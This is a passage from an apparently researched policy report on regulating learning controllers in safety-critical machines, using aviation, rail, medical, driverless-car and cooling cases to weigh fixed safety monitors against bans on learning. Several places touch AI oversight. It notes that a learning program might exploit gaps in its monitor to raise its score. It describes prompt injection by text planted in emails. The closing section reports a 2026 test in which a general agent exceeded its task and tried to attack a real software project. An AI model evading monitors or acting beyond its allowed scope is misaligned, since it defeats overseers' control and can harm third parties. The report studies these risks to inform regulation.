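The complex function does not have to meet that level. Under ASTM's 2021 edition, designers can upgrade it after certification with few changes to the approval, and one appendix covers a drone whose neural network adapts in flight. F3269 therefore offers a way around the lack of a method for certifying learning in service, because the proof concerns the monitor instead. However, ASTM only anticipates that authorities will accept aircraft on this basis, and it warns designers not to use a monitor to excuse a poor complex function.

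### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best operational evidence comes from a system that overrides fighter pilots, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. According to the laboratory, flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. If both figures are right, one simple manoeuvre could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

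In ASTM's worked example, ground-collision avoidance, the pilot is the "unassured function" because even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness. Pilots also keep learning throughout their careers. Auto GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, is therefore good evidence that a fixed monitor can protect a machine from a controller whose reasoning nobody can trace and whose learning nobody can freeze. It is weaker evidence about learning software, because pilots try to avoid the ground, while a program that learns by trial and error might repeatedly exploit a gap in the monitor if doing so improved its score.

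### Machine learning on the X-62A

The US Air Force has also let learned controllers fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within about 600 metres of it at 1,900 km/h. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

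Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* adds that engineers retrained the AI daily and installed the changes overnight. The aircraft therefore flew a rapid series of frozen controllers, each backed by the same human safeguard. No civil approval procedure described so far could keep pace with those changes. But the safeguard was a trained pilot's judgement, not a simple rule. Even if one unchanged controller had completed 21 flights without a failure, that record would rule out only failure rates above about 13% per flight.

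Engineers tested an automatic monitor on the same aircraft in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe software that continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state. The smallest safety margin along the simulated path becomes *h*. The software then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

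command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−β*h*)

The positive number β sets how close to the limit the backup's influence begins. Far from the limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally, but λ rises to one at the limit, where the backup has full control.

A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the monitor passed all 14 test points. The g-force still exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the model oversimplified how the aircraft's actuators behave. The monitor also intervened rather early above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it. On some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the monitor did not prevent this because its *h* contained no limit on speed loss.

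These flights did not use a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports testing a related monitor with a neural network in control, but only in simulation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) analyses an earlier plan for a real flight in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with another. The plan included three safeguards: a collision and boundary monitor, the aircraft's existing automatic safety cut-outs, and a safety pilot.

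The military programme has since moved to ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July 2026 that an AI agent was flying a converted standard F-16. Engineers had left the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot could take control with a switch.

### A camera whose answers a simple program can check

Rail has a harder problem than the F-16, because a driverless main-line train needs learned perception to tell whether the track is clear. The French software company CLEARSY has studied a way around this for the International Union of Railways. In this approach, the neural network must give an answer that an ordinary program can verify.

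In the version Henon (2025) presents in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, the network marks the path of the rails in an image from one camera. A designed controller then looks for rail edges along that path in the image from a second camera and checks that they are parallel, 1,435 mm apart, and no more curved or steep than real track. If they pass, the controller calculates how far the visible track extends. Otherwise it reports a clear distance of zero.

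CLEARSY trained the network on only 650 images from a train-simulation game, and it was about 90% accurate. That would be far too low for a component that had to be right on its own, but here a wrong path should fail the check and stop the train unnecessarily. Henon describes the result as "correct whatever the ML part does", provided the controller is correct. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) concludes that nobody needs to justify the network's inner workings.

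That conclusion depends on the assumption that only clear track can look like two such lines. A low object lying between the rails might leave both of them visible. The cameras in CLEARSY's proof of concept also had no zoom and measured distant track poorly. If such a system could confirm only 290 metres of clear track, the train in the earlier example would have to slow to 20 metres per second.

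Henon says the method works best where an answer is easier to check than to find. Tracing rails through a cluttered image is difficult, but checking the distance between two lines is simple geometry. Reading a signal lacks this advantage, because a program that could reliably confirm "this signal is red" would already have solved the problem of reading it.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

A train's backup can be very simple because a stopped train is normally safe, though the French rail authority gives a fire beside the track as an exception. An aircraft needs a backup that can keep flying. Auto GCAS does this for only a few seconds, then relies on a pilot to resume control. If the complex controller is the only pilot and has failed permanently, the backup must find an airport and land. Such a backup is no longer simple, and certifying it may be almost as hard as certifying a conventional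 autopilot.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor cannot respond to a danger that its sensors miss. Suppose a learned camera system misses one person in 1,000, and the monitor uses a separate sensor that also misses one in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. If the monitor instead relies on the camera system's network, both miss one person in 1,000. Partial overlap also matters. If one in ten of the camera's misses happens in fog that also blinds the second sensor, both fail at least once in 10,000 cases, which is 100 times the rate for independent errors.

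Running two copies of a learned component therefore adds little protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor instead, and extends the monitoring to perception as well as control.

### Needless interventions and changing mistakes

The safest threshold is often impractical. If engineers assumed braking of only 0.4 m/s² to allow for the worst rails, the monitor would require 2,080 m of clear track at 40 m/s. On a dry day with 1,500 m clear, it would stop the train unnecessarily. Sudden braking can injure standing passengers, and staff may start to disable a monitor that often stops trains without need. The U.S. Air Force required Auto GCAS to activate only when needed to prevent a collision. ASTM asks designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching between the two controllers.

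If a controller learns to run closer to the limit, the monitor has to act more often and so has more chances to fail. TR 5469 excludes learning from some ordinary process controllers for this reason. A less drastic remedy would be a fixed counter that permanently switches the machine to a designed controller after the monitor has intervened a set number of times.

Some monitors catch only some errors, and the share they catch can fall as the controller learns, as it did in Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car. The train monitor avoids this problem because the safety argument for it covers every possible command. A regulator should not treat a measured catch rate as equivalent to such an argument.

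### Slow harms

Thresholds work best for harm that happens at a recognisable moment. An insulin controller could damage a patient's eyes and kidneys by keeping glucose slightly too high for years without triggering an alarm. Doctors already know that average glucose matters, so engineers can add a limit on the monthly average, but they cannot set limits for harms that nobody has thought to measure.

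Slow changes can also make the monitor unreliable. If the train's controller learned to save time by braking late and hard, it might wear out the brakes until they no longer provided the guaranteed 0.8. Every stop would pass the monitor's checks until the train overran. The railway would have to inspect the brakes at intervals based on the hardest use the monitor permits.

### When is it enough to fix the monitor?

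The answer depends on the hazard, so one machine may need different rules for different functions:

| Hazard | Can a fixed monitor measure the danger? | Can a simple backup prevent the harm? | Enough to fix the monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro train hits the train ahead | Yes, with track equipment | Yes, by braking | Yes |
| F-16 flies into a mountain | Yes, from its path and terrain data | Yes, by rolling level and pulling up | Yes, if someone can fly it afterwards |
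| Main-line train hits a person | Not reliably without learned perception | Only if the person is far enough away | No |
| Insulin pump gives too much | Yes, but after a delay | Only partly, since the pump cannot take insulin back | No, the doses need limits too |
| Scan-reading software misses a cancer | No | No | No |

For the first two hazards, a regulator could allow even an open-ended learning controller to drive. The regulator would have to freeze the monitor, the backup, the switch and the checks on their inputs, and prevent the learning controller from altering any of them. It would also need to limit how often the monitor may intervene and keep verifying physical assumptions such as braking strength. For the other three hazards, the learning controller would perform part of the safety function, so it would still need to be assured even with a fixed monitor.

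## What is lost when learning is forbidden?

Where a fixed monitor is not enough, a regulator may decide to forbid learning. The loss depends on whether the ban covers only learning in service or also components trained beforehand. The wider ban would also exclude machines for tasks that engineers cannot write down as rules, such as driving a car through a city.

### Frozen models go out of date

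Hospitals have long used formulas fitted to past patients' records. One of them, EuroSCORE, predicts the risk of dying after heart surgery. It soon became outdated because surgical results improved so fast, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. A formula that still reflects the old death rates overstates the danger, and a surgeon who trusts it might turn away a patient who would have survived. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes similar losses of accuracy across many clinical fields, for regression formulas as well as advanced machine learning, so choosing a simpler model does not prevent them.

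*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss at one hospital in Perth, Australia. The researchers trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether a patient would need a bed, using only what nurses record on arrival. They then ran it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023 and compared it with versions retrained at regular intervals on all the earlier data.

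| Version | Average error, beds per day | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 7.4 | 0.047 |
| Retrained every six months | 4.0 | 0.026 |
| Retrained every three months | 4.5 | 0.028 |

The hospital admitted about 62 emergency patients a day. The frozen model's forecast was off by about 12% of that number, and the retrained models' forecasts by about 7%. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual rates. If a well-calibrated model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of admission, about 30% of them are admitted.

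A hospital could easily have missed this drift because the frozen model still ranked patients well while its totals became steadily less reliable. Between a patient who later needed a bed and one who went home, it gave the first a higher score 87.5% of the time, slightly more often than on its training data.

Retraining removed less than half of the bed error, and even the retrained versions got worse over the six years. The sharpest deterioration came in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19. Each retraining used data from every previous year, so the newest patients had little influence on the result. The small difference between retraining every three months and every six could easily be due to chance.

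More frequent updates may help elsewhere. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, another simulation on past records, found a calibration error of 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none. But a model that engineers retrain every week is still a series of frozen models if someone tests each version before release.

These results suggest a way to estimate what a ban on learning in service costs. Suppose a model loses accuracy at a steady rate *r*, its maker retrains it at intervals of *T*, and testing and approval take a time *D*. The data behind the model are then *D* old on the day of release and *D* + *T* old just before the next one, so the average loss is

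*r* × (*D* + *T*/2)

If a controller is retrained every six months and each update takes three months to approve, its training data are six months old on average. Monthly retraining reduces this only to three and a half months, because approval still takes three. A regulator could therefore keep a ban on learning in service and still recover much of the loss by approving updates faster, which is the purpose of the FDA's change control plans.

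Forbidding learning does the most harm when conditions change faster than regulators could approve updates. If an aircraft loses part of its tail, its controller has to adjust during that flight, and an insulin pump has to adjust to one patient's needs from week to week.

Learning in service can also make drift worse, because when people act on a model's predictions, they change the data it learns from next. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* makes this point about T-MACS, a formula that helps doctors diagnose heart attacks. Suppose a model warns that certain patients are in danger, doctors treat them early, and most recover. The new records show that such patients usually do well. A program that learned from those records without allowing for the treatment would stop giving the warning. A developer who retrains the model by hand can make the same mistake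 but has a chance to notice it before release.

### A simple function and 346 deaths

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a simple, fixed controller can be deadly. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. If a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS turned the horizontal tail to lower the nose.

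The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018 the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS lowered the nose, the pilots raised it, and a few seconds later MCAS lowered it again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157.

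MCAS was a designed controller, so either ban would have allowed it. The software followed its specification, but the specification was wrong. Boeing's safety analysis had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would respond quickly.

Boeing's correction did not involve learning either. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each nose-high event, and the pilot can always overpower it by pulling on the control column.

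The MCAS crashes show that a regulator would gain little from banning learning if it then examined fixed controllers less closely. The questions that mattered for MCAS were unrelated to learning: how much authority it had, how many sensors it depended on, and what would happen if pilots reacted slowly. The crashes do not show that a learning controller would have done better, because one that relied on the same faulty sensor might have learned something false from it.

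Fixed software helped after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. Nearly 400 aircraft were in service with the same MCAS, so authorities knew which ones to ground and Boeing needed only one correction. The disadvantage was that every aircraft had the same fault. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the uncorrected fleet could have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime.

### Waymo's record

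The best evidence that learned controllers can be safer than what they replace comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Cars are an unusual case in safety regulation. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* points out that ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, does not mention AI and so does not discourage it.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were also in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The largest improvement was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. The comparison follows the method of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by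 crash type to human benchmarks*, a journal paper on the first 56.7 million miles.

The 82% figure depends partly on an adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo must report every injury crash, but people do not report all of theirs to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate by assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74% lower. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and that comparison does not use the adjustment.

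An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reduction by city: 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90%. The size of the benefit evidently depends on which crashes researchers count and how they estimate the human rate, but the driverless cars had lower crash rates than human drivers in all three cities in both analyses.

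### Do Waymo's cars learn while they drive?

Waymo's published procedure suggests that its cars do not learn while in service. The company tests each new software version against fixed criteria before it goes on the road, which would make little sense if the cars then rewrote their own driving software. Waymo does not say outright, though, that the software stays the same between releases. If the software does stay fixed, the cars use learned controllers that change only when engineers replace them. Their record is then strong evidence against banning learned components, but it is not evidence for allowing learning in service.

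The figures also combine many software versions. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, warns that this makes firm conclusions difficult because the current software may differ from what drove many of those miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo answers that most of the miles are recent and that safety researchers commonly pool different versions, for example when they study automatic braking from several manufacturers. That is a good defence of the claim that Waymo's cars have reduced crashes so far, but it does not show that the next version will be safe.

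A regulator could test a single frozen version against human drivers fairly quickly, since Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week. If one version had three injury crashes in 4 million miles, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 1.9 per million miles, half the human rate. The human rate for serious-injury crashes is 0.21 per million miles, so by the 3/*n* rule one version would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate is no higher. This is far less testing than the billions of hours that aviation would require, because human drivers crash so often. A regulator could not run this test on software that changed every day.

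None of these comparisons covers freeways, which Waymo excluded because it had too few freeway miles. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. The company says nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

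Similar incidents had led Waymo to stop its freeway service in May. It made corrections and gradually resumed the service from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. A fleet able to learn in service from the first mistake might not have needed months to correct it, but a person would still have had to decide that the behaviour was wrong. These mistakes caused no collision, so a program that learned only from collisions would have learned nothing from them, or might have learned to treat the closed lane as a good route.

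Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of which did not yet have a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A fleet with a good average record can still have faults that many of its cars share.

### Energy savings

Cooling plants provide some of the clearest measurements of how much energy learning controllers can save. In 2018 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described a system that ran the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best permitted combination. Gamble and Gao reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system's savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months as it collected more data.

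Savings were smaller in ordinary buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in tests of a related system at two commercial sites.

The growth in savings from 12% to 30% is the best sign that continued learning helped, but engineers could have achieved much of it by retraining the networks on new data and installing fixed copies. The savings also apply only to cooling, so if cooling used a tenth of a site's electricity, a 30% saving would cut the site's total use by 3%.

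A ban limited to safety functions would leave these savings almost untouched, because in Google's data centres a conventional local controller checked each of the AI's commands against safety limits before carrying it out. A wider ban would sacrifice more of them. For example, TR 5469's limits on process controllers might rule out learning in a cooling plant whose failure would force other safety equipment to act.

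Some proposed uses are closer to the safety function. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists AI that decides when to switch on the heaters that keep railway points free of ice. Running the heaters less saves electricity, but frozen points can block a line. A designed controller could achieve part of that saving with a fixed rule based on rail temperature and the snow forecast. A ban on learning would therefore lose only the electricity that learning would save beyond the best fixed rule, which may be much less than it would save compared with running the heaters all winter.

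### Comparing accident counts

The following numbers are hypothetical. Over 10 million hours of operation, a fleet with a fixed controller has 20 accidents. Engineers expect a learning controller to have 10, but if it learns something dangerous it could have 100. Let *q* be the chance that this happens. If the regulator cares only about the average number of accidents, it should prefer the learning controller when

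10(1 − *q*) + 100*q* < 20

which means when *q* is below one in nine, or about 11%. Other assumptions change that limit a great deal:

| Assumption | Highest acceptable chance that learning goes wrong |
|---|---|
| As above | 11% |
| The accidents in the bad case are each ten times as severe | 1% |
| The regulator notices after 1 million hours and restores the fixed controller | 56% |
| A frozen controller with regular retraining would have 15 accidents | 6% |

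The third row shows the value of being able to restore the fixed controller. In the bad case, the fleet has about 10 accidents in its first million hours. If the regulator then switches back, the remaining 9 million hours bring 18 more, so the total is 28 instead of 100. The regulator could commit in advance to switching back after five accidents in a million hours. That rule would catch the dangerous controller about 97% of the time and wrongly stop a good one about 0.4% of the time. The regulator would have to keep counting accidents, because a learning controller may become dangerous later.

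This protection fails if people cannot notice the accidents one at a time. If every machine receives the same overnight update and fails in the next morning's frost, all the accidents might happen before anyone can respond, and the limit falls back to 11% or lower. Machines that learn separately are less likely to fail together, though they can learn the same mistake from similar experience. Central learning is easier to inspect but spreads errors faster, so a maker that uses it should install each update on a few machines first.

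Severity also matters, and an average can obscure it. A regulator might accept a small chance of 100 bad forecasts of hospital bed demand, since staff can open another ward. It might refuse the same chance of 100 toxic releases, even if learning did better on average, because the harm is irreversible and a single release could kill thousands.

The fixed controller's 20 accidents are also an estimate. The 737 MAX had no fatal accidents before October 2018, even though its fixed software already contained the fault. A fair comparison should therefore include a bad case for both controllers. If the fixed controller had a 2% chance of causing 100 accidents, its average would rise from 20 to 21.6 accidents, and the limit on *q* would rise from 11% to about 13%.

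The hardest number to obtain is *q*, because engineers have no test for what a controller might learn in five years. A maker would struggle to show that its product met even an 11% limit, unless fixed bounds or a monitor kept the worst case well below 100.

### Cheaper proofs for fixed software

AI is also making non-learning controllers easier to verify. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test checks one input at a time. These proofs used to be extremely slow to produce. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

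In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as a way to bring such proofs to ordinary projects. The proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the programs finish without crashing or misusing memory on any input under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

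Engineers don't need to trust the AI that writes a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, so the AI has to try again. A manufacturer could use such proofs to verify a train's braking logic, a safety monitor or the adjustment formula of a bounded adaptive controller. Repeating the proofs after each change would let it update fixed software more often, so less would be lost by banning learning in service.

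But a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Proving that MCAS followed its original specification would not have prevented either crash. An attempt to prove that one faulty sensor could never force the nose down would have failed and exposed the design flaw, but only if someone had thought to try it.

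Making proofs easier to produce also does little for tasks that nobody can specify, such as recognising a pedestrian in an image. For a driverless car, the practical alternative to a learned controller is therefore a human driver, and a ban on learned components would leave the crash rate of human drivers unchanged.

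## Should regulators prefer less general systems?

Generality and learning in service are separate properties. A large language model with frozen weights can write a letter, translate a manual and operate a computer program. The iLet insulin pump keeps adjusting its doses but can only deliver insulin. A ban on learning in service would let the frozen language model run a water-treatment plant but would forbid the pump. A regulator who finds the language model more worrying needs a rule that limits the range of tasks a system can perform.

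A *minimum-capability rule* says that a system may be no more general or adaptive than its task needs. It sets a ceiling on capability, whereas most safety rules set a floor. The phrase is not a settled term in law or engineering, and advocates of the idea use other words, such as proportionality, frugality or "tool AI". Suppose a water company wants software to set the speed of its pumps. The rule could take three forms, from weakest to strongest:

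- Under a *duty to justify*, the company must explain why it needs AI at all instead of, say, a timer and a level switch. Once it has given a reasonable explanation, it may choose any system.
- Under a *presumption for the narrowest adequate system*, the company must use a program that only sets pump speeds, unless it can show that no such program does the job.
- Under a *ban on general models in listed functions*, the regulator names certain functions, such as chlorine dosing, and no evidence would entitle the company to use a general model for them.

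Some existing rules come close to the weaker forms of this preference. The cyber-security agencies' joint guidance advises operators to consider whether they need AI, which resembles a duty to justify its use but is voluntary. The machine-learning row in EN 50716 works as a presumption against learned components, even narrow ones, rather than against general systems.

### Where the idea comes from

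Computer security has a related principle called *least privilege*. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* recommended that every program run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An airline's reservation agent, for example, may need to make and cancel bookings but not to print the passenger list. The principle limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs to audit after a misuse. It restricts a program's permissions rather than its abilities, so a very general model permitted only to open and close one valve would satisfy it.

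Another of their principles, *economy of mechanism*, is closer to a minimum-capability rule. Designers should keep protection mechanisms small and simple, because a mistake that opens an unwanted access path goes unnoticed in normal use. Reviewers have to find it by reading the software line by line, which is practical only if the software is small. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that departs from one deserves a careful review, which is roughly what a duty to justify would require.

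In 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation that applies proportionality to AI. Under it, anyone who uses AI should justify both the decision to use it and the choice of method, which should be proportionate to a legitimate aim. A general model could meet this standard if nothing narrower worked. The recommendation also reserves final decisions for humans when life is at stake, which would be impractical for a train's emergency brake.

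AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, a specification from the French standards body, defines a "frugal" AI service as one whose provider has shown that the service needs AI and that a solution using fewer resources would not meet the same objective. The provider must also follow good practices and question beforehand whether the service is needed. In AFNOR's terms, an efficient system reaches a fixed result with fewer resources, whereas a frugal one may accept a lower result that is good enough.

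AFNOR's aim is environmental, and it leaves security to other authorities. It expresses the yearly environmental cost of an AI system as

*ax* + *b* + *cy*

where *a* is the cost of one request, *x* the number of requests, *b* the cost of training and other fixed items, *c* the cost of one retraining and *y* the number of retrainings. A controller that acts once a second handles about 31.5 million requests a year, so even a small saving on each one matters. This favours small models that rarely retrain. But the same sum would count against a second sensor or an independent safety monitor, because both consume resources, so the most frugal design may not be the safest.

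The specification is voluntary and is not a French standard. Ecolab, the French environment ministry's innovation laboratory, followed it with the *Kit d’engagement IA frugale* (2025), a list of 15 good practices that organisations can copy into their own charters. MINUMECO's *Fiche pratique pour l’Achat Responsable de solutions IA* gives French public buyers questions to ask before deciding to use AI.

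### Rudin's two proposals

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes something closer to a presumption against "black boxes", models that are too complicated for people to understand or that their owners keep secret. She suggests that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would let companies use black boxes but make them report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

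Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS searched data from one Florida county and found three rules that predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, using only age, sex and the number of past offences. If people make mistakes in 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. The same arithmetic applies to a controller that depends on 130 sensors.

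A ban on learned components would have allowed COMPAS, a secret formula with 130 factors that experts designed by hand. It would have forbidden the three rules from CORELS, even though anyone can read them, because CORELS learned them from data.

CORELS also shows what a preference for simplicity costs. It looks for the set of rules that minimises

fraction of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

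where λ is the accuracy that the user will give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose a three-rule alarm for pump faults is wrong in 6% of cases and a ten-rule alarm in 2%. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.09 and 0.12, so the three-rule alarm wins. With λ at 0.005, they are 0.075 and 0.07, and the ten-rule alarm wins. Any regulator who prefers simpler systems is choosing a value of λ, even if nobody writes it down. Rudin's proposed mandate avoids the problem by applying only when performance is equal. Rudin also warns that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from using machine learning where it would help.

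### Services and tools

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which very capable AI consists of many services that each perform a task, and autonomous agents are only one kind of product. In a talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) called the approach "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". It is not a demand for regulation.

Drexler also argued in his talk that a system able to develop new services automatically is itself a form of general intelligence. A rule that examines components one at a time could miss such a system. For example, a utility might run 50 narrow programs and one more that writes a new program whenever staff request it. Each of the 51 could pass as narrow, but together they can do almost anything, so a regulator would have to apply the rule to the whole installation.

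The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent developers from combining high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy in one system. He worries that people could lose control of such a system, so his proposal applies whatever the system is used for. Developers could still build "tool AI" that lacks at least one of these properties.

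These proposals limit different things: permissions, resources, complexity, range of tasks and autonomy. A system that is limited in one way may not be limited in another. For example, a neural network that only detects pedestrians in camera images has a narrow range of tasks but is complex, with millions of weights that nobody can interpret. A minimum-capability rule has to specify which of these it limits, because the arguments for limiting one often fail for another.

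### Fewer behaviours to test

Suppose a pump controller reads three sensors, each with 100 possible readings. That gives a million combinations, which a computer that checks a million a second can test in one second. With ten such sensors, the same computer would need about 3 million years. A language model that writes 20-word instructions from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs. Most would be nonsense, but engineers could not list the dangerous ones.

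This is a strong argument for systems with few possible inputs and outputs, but a system with a narrow purpose may still have many. The pedestrian detector does only one job, yet nobody can test every image it might receive. Restricting a general model's output helps only partly. If the model can answer only "faster", "slower" or "hold", engineers can check that each command is harmless in itself, but they cannot predict which one it will give in a particular situation.

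The argument is therefore most convincing for functions simple enough that engineers can write down the rule, such as closing a valve at a pressure limit. Engineers can design a controller for those functions and may be able to check everything it does.

### A smaller attack surface

A system's *attack surface* is the set of points where an attacker can feed it data or commands. To mislead a controller that reads only a tank's level and pressure, an attacker must falsify those readings. If a general model also reads maintenance notes and emails, an attacker can also mislead it by planting text in them that looks like an instruction from the operator.

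The number of inputs explains most of this difference, and capability is a poor proxy for that number. A simple pump controller with an unprotected network connection may be easier to take over than a well-isolated general model, and the attacker could then do whatever the pump can do. A more capable system might detect that the reported level is impossible given the flow. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *fail-safe defaults* addresses the risk more directly. The designer lists what the system may access and blocks everything else, so a mistake usually causes a refusal, which someone soon notices.

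An operator could give a general model only the two numbers that the simple controller receives. That would remove most of the extra attack surface, but also most of the reason for using a general model, which is that it can use many kinds of information.

### One model in many utilities

Suppose 200 water companies each face a 1% chance per year that a hidden fault in their controller stops the supply. If they use different controllers and the faults are independent, an average of two companies a year lose their supply, and the chance that ten or more do so in the same year is about one in 25,000. If all 200 use the same model and the fault affects every copy, the average is still two a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that all 200 lose their supply.

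The average hides a large difference in harm. When two companies fail, their neighbours can send water tankers, but when all of them fail, nobody nearby can help. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least common mechanism* says that designers should minimise the machinery all users depend on. They add that a shared mechanism has to satisfy every user, which is presumably harder than satisfying one.

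Narrow software can also put the same flaw in many machines at once, as MCAS did across the Boeing 737 MAX fleet. Sharing software also lets one thorough review serve every user, as with the lookup tables common to aircraft that use the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. A regulator who fears simultaneous failure should therefore limit how many utilities depend on one system, however general it is.

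General models make failures that span several industries more likely. A fault in a controller built only for water plants stays within the water industry, but a fault in a general model could affect water plants, power grids and hospital equipment at the same time. If the grid failed, the water companies' pumps would need backup power just when their own controllers were failing. Any limit on the number of copies of a model in use should therefore count copies across all industries.

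### Acting outside the task

A program that can only set pump speeds cannot send an email, but a general agent might if it judged that doing so would help it reach its goal. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a general agent tried to attack a real software project outside its task, though it caused no real-world harm (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that its model had exceeded the scope of the test, which ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with other companies' models in simulated versions of the test, so a utility could not rely on changing suppliers to avoid the problem.

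This is good evidence that telling an agent to stay within a task may not be enough. It is weaker evidence for banning general models, because the agent needed internet access to reach the project. Least privilege would have blocked that route without making the model less general.

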